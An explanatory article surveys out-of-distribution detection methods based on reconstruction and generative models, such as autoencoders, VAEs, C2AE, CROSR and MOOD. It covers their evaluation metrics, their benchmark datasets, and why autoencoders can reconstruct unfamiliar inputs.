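# Out-of-distribution detection by reconstruction and by generative adversarial networks, and its dependence on sample quality

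## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how is it tested?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector works alongside a machine learning model and flags inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, such as images of a class absent from training. A person or a fallback system can then deal with the flagged inputs. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). One family of detectors reconstructs each input and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the input is OOD. Another uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce artificial data. Neither family needs a collection of real outliers, but both depend on how well a generative model has learned the training distribution.

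### The task

An image classifier with ten classes can't answer "none of these". Its last step, the softmax, takes the exponential of each class's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the ten probabilities sum to one whatever the input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 92% on letters in assorted typefaces. They attribute this high confidence to the exponential, which turns small differences between class scores into large differences in probability.

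*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of when OOD detection is needed. A food classifier should reject a selfie, and a self-driving car should hand over control in a scene unlike any in its training data. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) classes OOD detection as run-time error detection, a safeguard against mistakes that better training fails to prevent.

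Formally, a detector is a score and a threshold. In the notation of Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, the score $s(x)$ rises with how foreign the input $x$ looks, and the detector applies the rule

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{OOD}) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \lambda \\ 0 \ (\text{ID}) & \text{if } s(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

The score need not be a probability. A builder can choose the threshold $\lambda$ using only ID data, for instance so that 5% of held-out ID inputs are flagged as OOD. Estimating the share of outliers that this threshold catches requires examples of outliers.

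The standard baseline OOD score is the negative of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's probability for its top class, so low confidence gives a high OOD score. This score can separate digits from noise even though the classifier is 91% confident on noise, because it is usually even more confident on real digits. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, a random digit got a higher confidence than a random noise image 90% of the time.

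Researchers disagree about how different an input must be from the training data to count as OOD. Yang and colleagues separate semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images change in style or source. Most OOD work targets semantic shift, since people generally want a dog classifier to work on an unusual photograph of a dog. Valdenegro-Toro defines in-distribution more narrowly and counts dog breeds missing from the training set as OOD. Neither definition is wrong, but a detector that performs well under one may perform poorly under the other.

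### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) describes three parts: an encoder $e$, the code $z = e(x)$, and a decoder $d$ that produces the copy $\hat{x} = d(z)$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error, typically the squared distance $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, averaged over the training set. The code has to be short or limited in some other way, because otherwise the network can learn the identity function and copy every input perfectly, and a perfect copy would carry no information about which distribution the input came from. A plain autoencoder has no built-in way to produce new samples.

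A GAN does produce new samples. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Their joint objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

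The first term is highest when $D$ assigns real data a probability near 1, and the second when $D$ assigns generated samples a probability near 0, so training $D$ increases their sum. The generator affects only the second term, and lowers it by making samples that $D$ rates as real. For a fixed generator whose samples have density $p_g$, the best discriminator is $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$. Goodfellow and colleagues substitute this into the objective and show that its minimum over $G$ occurs only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, where the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere.

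That proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real training alternates small updates to the two networks, and it can fail if the generator is updated too much relative to the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a "Helvetica scenario" in which many different values of $z$ lead to the same output. This is now usually called mode collapse, where the generator fails to produce some kinds of example found in its training data.

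Diffusion models are the newer alternative, and they have no opposing network. A fixed forward process adds Gaussian noise to a training image over many small steps, and a neural network learns to reverse it; *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out this standard formulation. The noisy image at step $t$ has a simple form,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \varepsilon$$

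where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the learned denoising step again and again, as *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) explains. This takes many passes through the network, where a GAN needs one.

### Two jobs for a generative model

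A detector can use a generative model trained only on ID data, comparing each test input with the closest output the model can produce. For an autoencoder, this is its reconstruction of the input. A GAN has no encoder, so the detector must search for the $z$ whose output is closest to the input, a procedure called GAN inversion. This approach assumes that a good match exists for an ID input and that none exists for an OOD input (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*), but either assumption can be false.

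The other use of a generative model is to supply artificial outliers for training. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) trains a GAN to make images near the edge of the ID data, and trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes for those images. After training, the detector uses only the classifier's confidence and no longer needs the generator.

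"Sample quality" covers two properties, fidelity and coverage. Fidelity is how closely each generated sample resembles real data, and coverage is how much of the desired variety the samples include. For example, a generator trained on all ten digits has high fidelity but very low coverage if it produces only flawless 1s, and the reverse if it produces smudged versions of every digit. The desired variety depends on how the samples are used. A generator used as a reference for in-distribution (ID) data should cover that data, because any kind of ID image it cannot produce will look like an outlier. Outliers generated to train a classifier should cover the area around the ID data on every side. They should not include perfect copies of ID images, because these would train the classifier to assign low confidence to images it should recognise.

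### What "without outlier exposure" rules out

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The method trains a detector on a large auxiliary set of real outliers, disjoint from the test outliers. For small photographs, for example, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing images that also appear in the ID datasets. The method works well, often better than using synthetic outliers, but Yang and colleagues note that a suitable collection may not be available in practice.

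A method "without outlier exposure" trains on no real outliers, though it may use class labels for the ID data and train on outliers it creates itself. This condition is easy to break without anyone noticing, because information about outliers can also get in when someone chooses the method's settings.

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest case of tuning a detector on images from the OOD datasets used to test it. They describe their GAN method as trained only on ID datasets, which is true of the network weights, but they add in an appendix that they tuned the method on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. They list 21 values for the weight of the outlier term, two batch sizes and three learning rates, and from these 126 possible combinations they kept the one with the lowest detection error on those images. Someone deploying the detector against unknown outliers couldn't do this. Hendrycks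 and colleagues noticed the problem and did not treat the results as directly comparable with their own, for which they had tuned on separate validation outliers. The problem also affects OpenGAN, a later detector that uses a GAN's discriminator as its score, for which Salehi and colleagues list a validation set as "crucial".

### Scoring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of an OOD detector, because if one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Researchers mostly report two other numbers.

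AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. A useless detector gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.9. That makes six ID–OOD pairs. The outlier at 0.9 beats all three ID inputs, and the outlier at 0.5 beats two of them and loses to the 0.6. Five wins out of six give an AUROC of 83%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

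FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. With only two OOD inputs, catching 95% means catching both, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.5. The ID input at 0.6 then sets off a false alarm, so FPR95 is one in three, or 33%.

Some papers swap the roles of ID inputs and outliers. Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then count the outliers it rejects. In the example, accepting all three ID inputs requires a threshold above 0.6, so the outlier at 0.5 is also accepted and the miss rate is 50%. The same five scores gave 33% earlier. AUROC is the same either way, which is one good reason to prefer it for comparing papers.

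However, a detector with a fairly high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the MSP baseline had an average AUROC of 89.3% but an FPR95 of 34.9%. On 10,000 images of which 100 are OOD, that detector, set to catch 95 of the 100 outliers, would also raise about 3,455 false alarms.

### The test datasets

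Almost all the evidence on these methods comes from a handful of image collections.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Classes | Training images | Per class (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28×28 | 10 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| SVHN | House numbers, colour | 32×32 | 10 | 73,257 | about 7,300 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
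| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, people, objects, scenes | 32×32 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Subset of ImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 100,000 | 500 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of all kinds | Varies, often cropped to 224×224 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | about 1,280 |

SVHN also comes with a large extra set. Hendrycks and colleagues included it and trained on 604,388 images, while Lee and colleagues left it out. The datasets become much more varied down the table. MNIST digits are pale strokes on a blank background, and SVHN adds colour, lighting and neighbouring digits. A single CIFAR-10 class such as "bird" includes many species, poses and backgrounds, and CIFAR-100 spreads the same number of images over ten times as many classes.

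A test pairs one dataset as ID with another as OOD, and the result depends heavily on the pair. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. According to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), the widely used OpenOOD benchmark treats CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD for the CIFAR datasets, and MNIST, SVHN, textures and photographs of places as far-OOD. The pickup trucks in CIFAR-100, for example, resemble the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10. Mohseni and colleagues judged performance to be much worse on near-OOD inputs than on far-OOD ones. Even plainly different data don't separate completely. When Valdenegro-Toro tested a digit classifier on pictures of clothing, the AUROC was 97%, but the classifier still made very confident predictions for some garments.

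Near-OOD tests are also easy to build incorrectly. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports an AUROC of 32.6% for one detector on a document benchmark, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model had been trained on the "OOD" class, which was chosen because it resembled the others. When the researchers retrained the model without that class, the AUROC on it rose to 91.1%. They checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for the same mistake and concluded that the usual practice of taking outliers from a different dataset does not introduce it.

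## How does reconstruction reveal an unfamiliar input?

The simplest reconstruction detector uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the OOD score. Some later systems attach a decoder to a classifier, while others reconstruct images only during training and take the OOD score from the network's internal features.

### The autoencoder detector

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, set out the usual procedure:

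1. Train an autoencoder with a bottleneck (a code with fewer numbers than the input) to reduce its average reconstruction error on ID data alone.
2. Score a new input by its own error, $s(x) = \lVert x - d(e(x)) \rVert^2$.
3. Flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose, for example, that the training data are points in the plane on the line $y = x$, such as (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the code is a single number. One number is enough because the two coordinates are always equal. An encoder that averages the coordinates and a decoder that outputs this average twice will copy every training point perfectly. The point (3, 3) has code 3 and comes back as (3, 3). The point (2, 0), which is off the line, has code 1 and comes back as (1, 1), with a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2.

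The squared error of this autoencoder at a point $(x, y)$ is $(x-y)^2/2$, the squared distance from the point to the line. Real data would scatter a little around the line, but a threshold of 0.1 would still accept a nearby point such as (1, 1.2), whose error is 0.02, and reject (2, 0), whose error is 2.

If the code had two numbers instead of one, the network could copy (2, 0) exactly and the detector would miss it. A network with too narrow a code also reconstructs ID inputs poorly. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists this sensitivity to the bottleneck among the persistent problems of reconstruction methods.

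### The assumption and its history

The method assumes that the network copies ID inputs better than other inputs. Training lowers the error on ID data, but the loss contains no outliers, so nothing in it raises the error on them. A narrow code is meant to represent only patterns common in the training data, but it sometimes represents others too.

The reasoning is older than deep learning. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that best fits a dataset, and an input's distance from that surface can serve as an anomaly score. In the example above, PCA would find the line $y = x$ and do as well as the autoencoder. But PCA has trouble with curved data, such as points on a circle. Each point can be described by one number, its angle, but no straight line passes close to all the points. A neural network can fit such data because it can learn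 a curved surface.

Sakurada and Yairi (2014), in *Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders with Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, tested this advantage on spacecraft telemetry and on artificial data from the Lorenz system, a set of equations whose solutions trace a chaotic, curved path. They compared autoencoders with ordinary PCA and with kernel PCA, which applies PCA after a fixed nonlinear transformation. The autoencoders detected subtle anomalies that ordinary PCA missed. In a companion paper, *Dimensionality Reduction with the Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection of Spacecrafts* (2014), they add that an "over-complete" code, which has more features than the data have dimensions, can improve accuracy, so the code does not have to be narrow.

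This was an early use of the idea with neural networks, but Sakurada and Yairi cite an earlier one. In 2002, Williams and colleagues studied outlier detection with "replicator" networks, which also learn to reproduce their inputs.

### Reconstruction probability

A plain reconstruction error treats every part of the input alike. An error of 0.2 in a pixel that hardly ever varies counts the same as an error of 0.2 in a pixel that varies a lot. An and Cho address this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which the encoder and decoder output probability distributions. For an input $x$, the encoder gives a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over codes. For each code $z$, the decoder gives a mean and a variance for every part of the input, which together define $p(x \mid z)$. Training maximises

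$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder assigns the original input a high probability. The second is a penalty that keeps the codes close to a simple fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard normal. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability the model assigns to the input.

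The OOD score uses only the first term, which An and Cho call the reconstruction probability. The detector draws several codes from $q(z \mid x)$, calculates how likely the original input is under each one, and averages the results. It flags inputs with a low average. An error of 0.2 in a pixel lowers the log-probability by 2 if the decoder's standard deviation for that pixel is 0.1, but by only 0.125 if the standard deviation is 0.4.

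For continuous inputs such as pixel brightness, the decoder outputs a probability density, which can exceed 1 and changes with the units of measurement. This weakens An and Cho's further argument that a probability makes the threshold more objective because 1% means the same thing for any data. A builder still has to set the threshold from data, and An and Cho used a validation set to choose the threshold for their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

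The gain in accuracy was modest. An and Cho trained on nine of the ten MNIST digits, treated the remaining digit as the outlier, and repeated this for every digit. The average AUROC was 73% for the VAE, 69% for an ordinary autoencoder and 59% for PCA. All three methods fell far below chance when the outlier was the digit 1. On records of network traffic, with training on normal traffic only, the VAE scored 79.5% on one type of attack and the autoencoder scored 72.7%. On the other three types, their scores were within half a point of each other.

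### A decoder attached to a classifier

Many systems that need an OOD detector already have a classifier. Training a network to classify does little to preserve information that doesn't help distinguish the classes, even if that information would reveal an outlier. Training the same network to reconstruct its input as well is one way to preserve more of that information.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this in the paper that introduced the MSP baseline. They attached a decoder to a classifier and trained the two together on ID data. They then froze those layers and added an "abnormality module", a few layers that use the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. The module scores how normal the input looks.

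Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the abnormality module on artificial outliers, teaching it to separate clean training examples from corrupted copies. For speech they added white, brown or pink noise, and for MNIST they blurred or rotated the digits or added noise to them. The method still detects without outlier exposure, since every outlier was made from ID data, but it doesn't rely on reconstruction error alone.

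The module worked well on outliers it had not trained on. On speech, where most of the test outliers were recordings with background noise, such as that of airports and restaurants, the average AUROC rose from 80% with MSP to 97%. The noise raised the classifier's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, so the classifier's confidence was little help in detecting it. On MNIST, with letters, photographs and noise as outliers, the average rose from 93% to 100%. The lowest result was 90%, on Chinese speech, the only speech outliers that were not noisy versions of the ID recordings. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test a module without the decoder, so much of the improvement may come from training on corrupted examples.

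### CROSR and C2AE

In open-set recognition, a model must classify inputs from known classes and reject all others. Two open-set classifiers use reconstruction in different ways.

*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROSR, which reconstructs inputs during training but does not use the reconstruction error afterwards. Its network produces class scores $y$ and a set of short codes $z$. Narrow side branches at several depths of the network each produce a code of 32 numbers, so the main path can stay wide enough to classify well. Salehi and colleagues explain that the layer used for classification loses too much information to separate known from unknown inputs by itself. Training minimises the classification error plus the error of a decoder that rebuilds the input from $z$.

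After training, CROSR no longer needs the decoder. It joins $y$ and $z$ into one vector and measures the distance from this vector to the average vector of each class:

$$d(x, C_i) = \lVert [y, z] - \mu_i \rVert$$

CROSR fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the training examples furthest from their class average. It uses this distribution to convert the distance into a probability that the input belongs to the class.

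Yoshihashi and colleagues compared CROSR with OpenMax, an earlier method that applies the same kind of distance only to the class scores. They report F1 averaged over the ten known classes and the "unknown" class. With MNIST as the known data and handwritten letters as the unknowns, F1 rose from 0.680 to 0.793. With pure noise as the unknowns, the easiest case, it fell from 0.890 to 0.826. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and cropped ImageNet photographs as the unknowns, it rose from 0.660 to 0.721 for a plain convolutional network.

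They conclude that on natural images a reconstruction loss helps only if the detector also uses the codes. Their results with a plain network support this, since adding the loss alone gave an F1 of 0.655. But with DenseNet, a stronger network, the loss alone raised F1 from 0.696 to 0.729, and using the codes added only another 0.004.

In *C2AE*, Oza and Patel (2019) use reconstruction error as the score, but they make the reconstruction depend on a class label. They first train an ordinary classifier and freeze it, then train a decoder that receives the classifier's internal code together with a label. The decoder must reproduce the input when the label is correct. When the label is wrong, its target is a different training image, which teaches it to reproduce the input badly. The loss weights the correct-label task by 0.9 and the wrong-label task by 0.1.

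At test time, C2AE tries every known label and keeps the lowest reconstruction error. It should reconstruct an input from a known class well under the correct label, but an input from an unknown class badly under every label, since none is correct. Training with wrong labels partly fills a gap in the plain autoencoder, because it teaches the decoder to reconstruct badly when the label doesn't match, without needing real outliers. The method requires one decoder pass per known class, which would mean 1,000 passes per image on ImageNet.

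Oza and Patel tested C2AE by splitting datasets into known and unknown classes. The baseline figures are from an earlier paper that used a similar network.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | MSP AUROC | C2AE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from MNIST | Other 4 | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| 6 from SVHN | Other 4 | 88.6% | 92.2% |
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | Other 4 | 67.7% | 89.5% |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 93.7% |
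| 20 from Tiny ImageNet | Other 180 | 57.7% | 74.8% |

The improvement is largest on natural photographs, where the baseline scores lowest, though 74.8% on Tiny ImageNet is still poor. Yoshihashi and colleagues used the same test procedure on the digit datasets, where CROSR scored 99.1% on MNIST and 89.9% on SVHN. Neither method is clearly better on these datasets.

Oza and Patel set C2AE's threshold from the decoder's errors on the training data under correct and wrong labels, which requires no outliers. But the calculation also needs an estimate of how common unknown inputs will be, and they based this estimate on the number of unknown classes in the test, which nobody would know in practice. A fixed estimate of one half worked almost as well, and the AUROC figures don't depend on the threshold.

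### Masked image modelling

Masked image modelling trains a network to predict the hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, used this training to build a detector called MOOD. They argue that classifiers learn shortcuts, such as telling cats from dogs by their ears, while filling in missing patches requires knowing more fully what the images look like.

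MOOD trains a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, in three stages. The network first predicts masked patches on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million photographs in roughly 21,000 categories. It then learns to classify the same collection using its labels, and finally learns to classify the ID dataset. MOOD never computes a reconstruction error for a test image. It takes the network's internal features $z$ and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

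$$s(x) = \min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features within classes. A deviation counts for more in a direction where ID features vary little.

MOOD far outperformed earlier reconstruction detectors. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, a difficult near-OOD pair, its AUROC was 98.3%, against 96.2% for the best previous method, which used a larger network. It performed less well on some very similar classes. When Li and colleagues trained it on cats alone and tested it on dogs, the AUROC was 75.5%.

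The paper's experiments contradict its subtitle, "Masked Image Modeling is All You Need". The table gives the AUROC for three ID datasets, averaged over several OOD datasets. ImageNet-30 is a 30-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked images only | 74.5% | 62.2% | 51.1% |
| Masked images, then ID labels | 97.0% | 89.6% | 92.9% |
| Masked images, then ImageNet-21k labels, then ID labels (MOOD) | 99.7% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
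| Classification pretraining without masked images | 98.5% | 86.7% | 98.8% |

Masked training alone is barely better than chance on ImageNet-30, and most of the improvement comes from labels. MOOD uses both masked images and ImageNet-21k labels, so comparing it with classification pretraining doesn't directly show the effect of masking. Masking seems to add a lot on CIFAR-100, a little on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on ImageNet-30.

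The amount of pretraining data matters too. ImageNet-21k has about 280 times as many images as CIFAR-10, and its categories probably include many of the things that appear in the OOD test sets. Li and colleagues' claim that MOOD uses no OOD samples is true only in the sense that nobody labelled any images as outliers. In the follow-up paper *MOODv2*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) concede that detection becomes nearly trivial if the network has already seen similar images, and that ImageNet-21k probably overlaps with test sets such as CIFAR.

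They therefore switched to OOD datasets that they call "unnatural", which they say rule out any overlap. That claim seems too strong, because one of the datasets, iNaturalist, consists of photographs of plant and animal species. With ImageNet as ID, features from masked training reached an average AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 81.4% for the best alternative form of pretraining.

The best score in MOODv2 comes from ViM, a method that fits a flat surface to the ID features with PCA and measures how far a new feature vector lies from it, as in the $y = x$ example. This distance is a reconstruction error, computed on features instead of pixels. ViM combines it with the class scores, but on the masked-training features the distance alone reached 94.9%.

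The features probably don't have to come from reconstruction. In MOODv2, DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images mainly by comparing different views of them, reached at most 67.6% on ImageNet. Its MSP score was close to chance. Li and colleagues say they fine-tuned the model to classify ImageNet, so this result is strange and there may have been a problem with the set-up. Barkley and colleagues got much better results from its successor, DINOv3. They trained a small diffusion model on DINOv3's features to measure how typical a feature vector is, and reached 94.3% with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, without any labels or fine-tuning. With larger pretrained networks, a simple Mahalanobis distance did almost as well.

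A better classifier does not always provide better features for detection. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares many pretrained vision models with ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset, and reports that even an accuracy advantage of more than ten points did not reliably lead to better detection.

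## Why do autoencoders reconstruct inputs they have never seen?

An autoencoder may reproduce an outlier almost unchanged if the outlier lies on or near the set of outputs its decoder can produce. This set usually extends beyond the training data and across the gaps between groups of it, and ordinary training does nothing to shrink it. Researchers have offered several more specific explanations, most of which come with a remedy.

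### Zero error far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply by matrices, has zero reconstruction error on some points arbitrarily far from its training data. Once fully trained on data centred at zero, it projects each input onto the same flat surface as PCA. The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = VV^\top x$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the surface.

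Now take any code $c$ and the point $a = Vc$, which lies on the surface. Since the columns of $V$ are perpendicular and have length 1, $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, so

$$\hat{a} = VV^\top V c = Vc = a$$

The reconstruction error is zero for every code $c$. Since $a$ has the same norm as $c$, a code with a larger norm moves $a$ further from the data without increasing the error.

In the earlier example of data on the line $y = x$, the autoencoder encodes the point (100, 100) as 100 and reconstructs it exactly. If the training points run from (1, 1) to (3, 3), this point is about 137 units from the nearest one. The slightly noisy ID point (1, 1.2) had a small error, so the detector ranks (100, 100) as more normal, and no error threshold can reject (100, 100) while accepting (1, 1.2).

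The proof shows that such points exist, but it doesn't show that any real outliers are among them. A random image with thousands of pixels would almost never lie exactly on a surface with a few dimensions. But a detector can still fail on an outlier with nonzero error if that error is smaller than the error of some ID inputs.

### Extrapolation and interpolation

Most autoencoders are nonlinear, usually because they contain ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Far enough from the data, moving further out no longer switches any units on or off, so the network is linear from there on. Bouman and Heskes argue that it can then copy distant points much as a linear autoencoder does, although a mismatch between encoder and decoder may eventually raise the error.

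They tested this on artificial two-dimensional data, with 100 points per cluster and a code of one number, and found two kinds of failure. The first, extrapolation, is accurate reconstruction beyond the data. ReLU networks extrapolated when trained on either a single round cluster or points scattered around a parabola. For the round cluster, the error in one region well outside the data was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. The second, interpolation, is accurate reconstruction in the gap between clusters, and it occurred when the training data formed two clusters. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, prevented the extrapolation but left a strip of low error between the two clusters. Deep networks with sigmoid units are also harder to train.

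On MNIST, Bouman and Heskes used a convolutional autoencoder that compresses each image to a code of two numbers. They decoded a grid of codes, passed the resulting images back through the network, and looked for images with a low reconstruction error. When the normal digits were 4, 5 and 7, a code outside the range of the training codes produced a shape that resembled none of the three. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for a real digit was 8.47. When the normal digits were 0 and 1, a code between the two groups produced a blend of a 0 and a 1. Its error was 0.022, while real digits had errors of at least 1.61.

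This search deliberately looks for failures, so it doesn't estimate how often they happen. The failures depended on the choice of digits and on the random seed, and some low-error regions vanished in one pass through the training data and came back in the next. One region at the edge of the 1s contained only an unusually slanted 1, which most users would want the detector to accept. Someone with no outliers can't tell from reconstruction errors on in-distribution data whether a particular network has the problem. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for outliers with low error before relying on a detector. When the code has too many dimensions to search on a grid, they suggest a gradient-based search.

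### Checking where the code lies

The point (100, 100) has a perfect reconstruction but a very unusual code. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, therefore add a second term to the score:

$$s(x) = \alpha\, D_M(e(x)) + \beta\, \ell(x, \hat{x})$$

Here $\ell$ is the reconstruction error and $D_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the input's code to the average training code. If the training codes average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the code 100 is 98 standard deviations away, so the detector catches the outlier. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ divide each term by its standard deviation on held-out ID data, so choosing them requires no outliers. The distance term adds little overhead, since the detector stores only an average and a covariance matrix.

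Denouden and colleagues trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time and treated the other nine as outliers. At the code size that worked best for reconstruction error alone, the combined score raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits. The AUROC rose from 77.8% to 83.6% for the digit 8 but fell from 92.0% to 80.2% for the digit 5. The combined score helps most when the code is too long. For the digit 2 with a code of 64 numbers, it raised the AUROC from 69.6% to 93.7%.

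These tests use only one digit as the normal class, so they don't cover interpolation between classes, where the method could make detection worse. Suppose the codes of two normal classes cluster around −5 and 5. The average code is 0, so a blend of the two classes with code 0 is at distance zero from the average, closer than any real example of either class. Measuring the distance to each class separately would avoid this, but requires class labels or another way to find the clusters.

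Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, use the position of an input's code to make its reconstruction worse. Their model is a normalising flow, an invertible network whose code has as many dimensions as the input. It learns to give in-distribution (ID) inputs codes that follow a standard normal distribution. A flow would reconstruct every input perfectly in exact arithmetic, but in practice it makes small numerical errors, which Osada and colleagues expect to be larger for inputs that lie off the surface formed by the ID data.

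Almost all draws from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions have a length close to $\sqrt{d}$. Before decoding, the method changes the length of the code $z$ by an amount proportional to

$$\xi(z) = -\operatorname{sign}(\lVert z \rVert - \sqrt{d}) \left( \frac{\lVert z \rVert - \sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{d}} \right)^2$$

A code of typical length hardly moves, so the autoencoder reconstructs the input accurately, but a code of unusual length moves further and the reconstruction error grows. Osada and colleagues report an average AUROC above 95% on ImageNet. Their method requires a code as large as the image and one more setting to choose, the strength of the penalty.

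They explain why length alone is a poor score with the five-dimensional code $(\sqrt{5}, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, which has a typical length but is, in their view, very improbable. The example doesn't work, because a standard normal distribution gives this code the same density as $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$. A score based on length alone still ignores direction, which may matter when the ID codes don't follow the normal distribution exactly.

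### Mixtures of normal classes

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) treat extrapolation and interpolation as the same fault, a network that can reproduce too much. They also describe the opposite fault, a network that can reproduce too little. If one normal class varies along the x-axis of a three-dimensional space and another along the y-axis, the union of the two classes is the pair of axes. Their join is the whole xy-plane, which contains every sum of a point from one axis and a point from the other. Their meet is what the classes share, which here is only the origin.

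An ideal detector would reconstruct only the union of the two axes. A network that has learned the whole floor, the plane containing both axes, will still detect the outlier (0, 0, 2), which is 2 units above it. But it will also copy (2, 2, 0) perfectly, even though that point is 2 units from the nearest normal point. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness. A linear network can't avoid it, because if it copies (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) exactly, it must also copy their sum. A nonlinear network can in principle learn just the two axes, but an ordinary reconstruction loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

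Too little capacity causes "meet preference", where the network keeps the variation that the classes share and loses the variation specific to each. For a linear autoencoder, Yamaç and colleagues give conditions under which this must happen. Suppose there are $M$ equally common classes, with variance $\sigma_W^2$ along each shared direction and $\sigma_C^2$ along each direction that only one class uses. Averaged over all the data, the variance along a class-specific direction is just $\sigma_C^2 / M$. A network with a short code therefore keeps the shared directions first whenever

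$$\sigma_W^2 > \frac{\sigma_C^2}{M}$$

With ten classes, this holds even if the class-specific variance is nine times the shared variance. The network then reconstructs normal inputs badly and raises false alarms. The proof assumes that the class-specific directions are perpendicular. The distances in the floor example equal reconstruction errors only if the network always returns the nearest point it can produce, which real autoencoders don't guarantee either.

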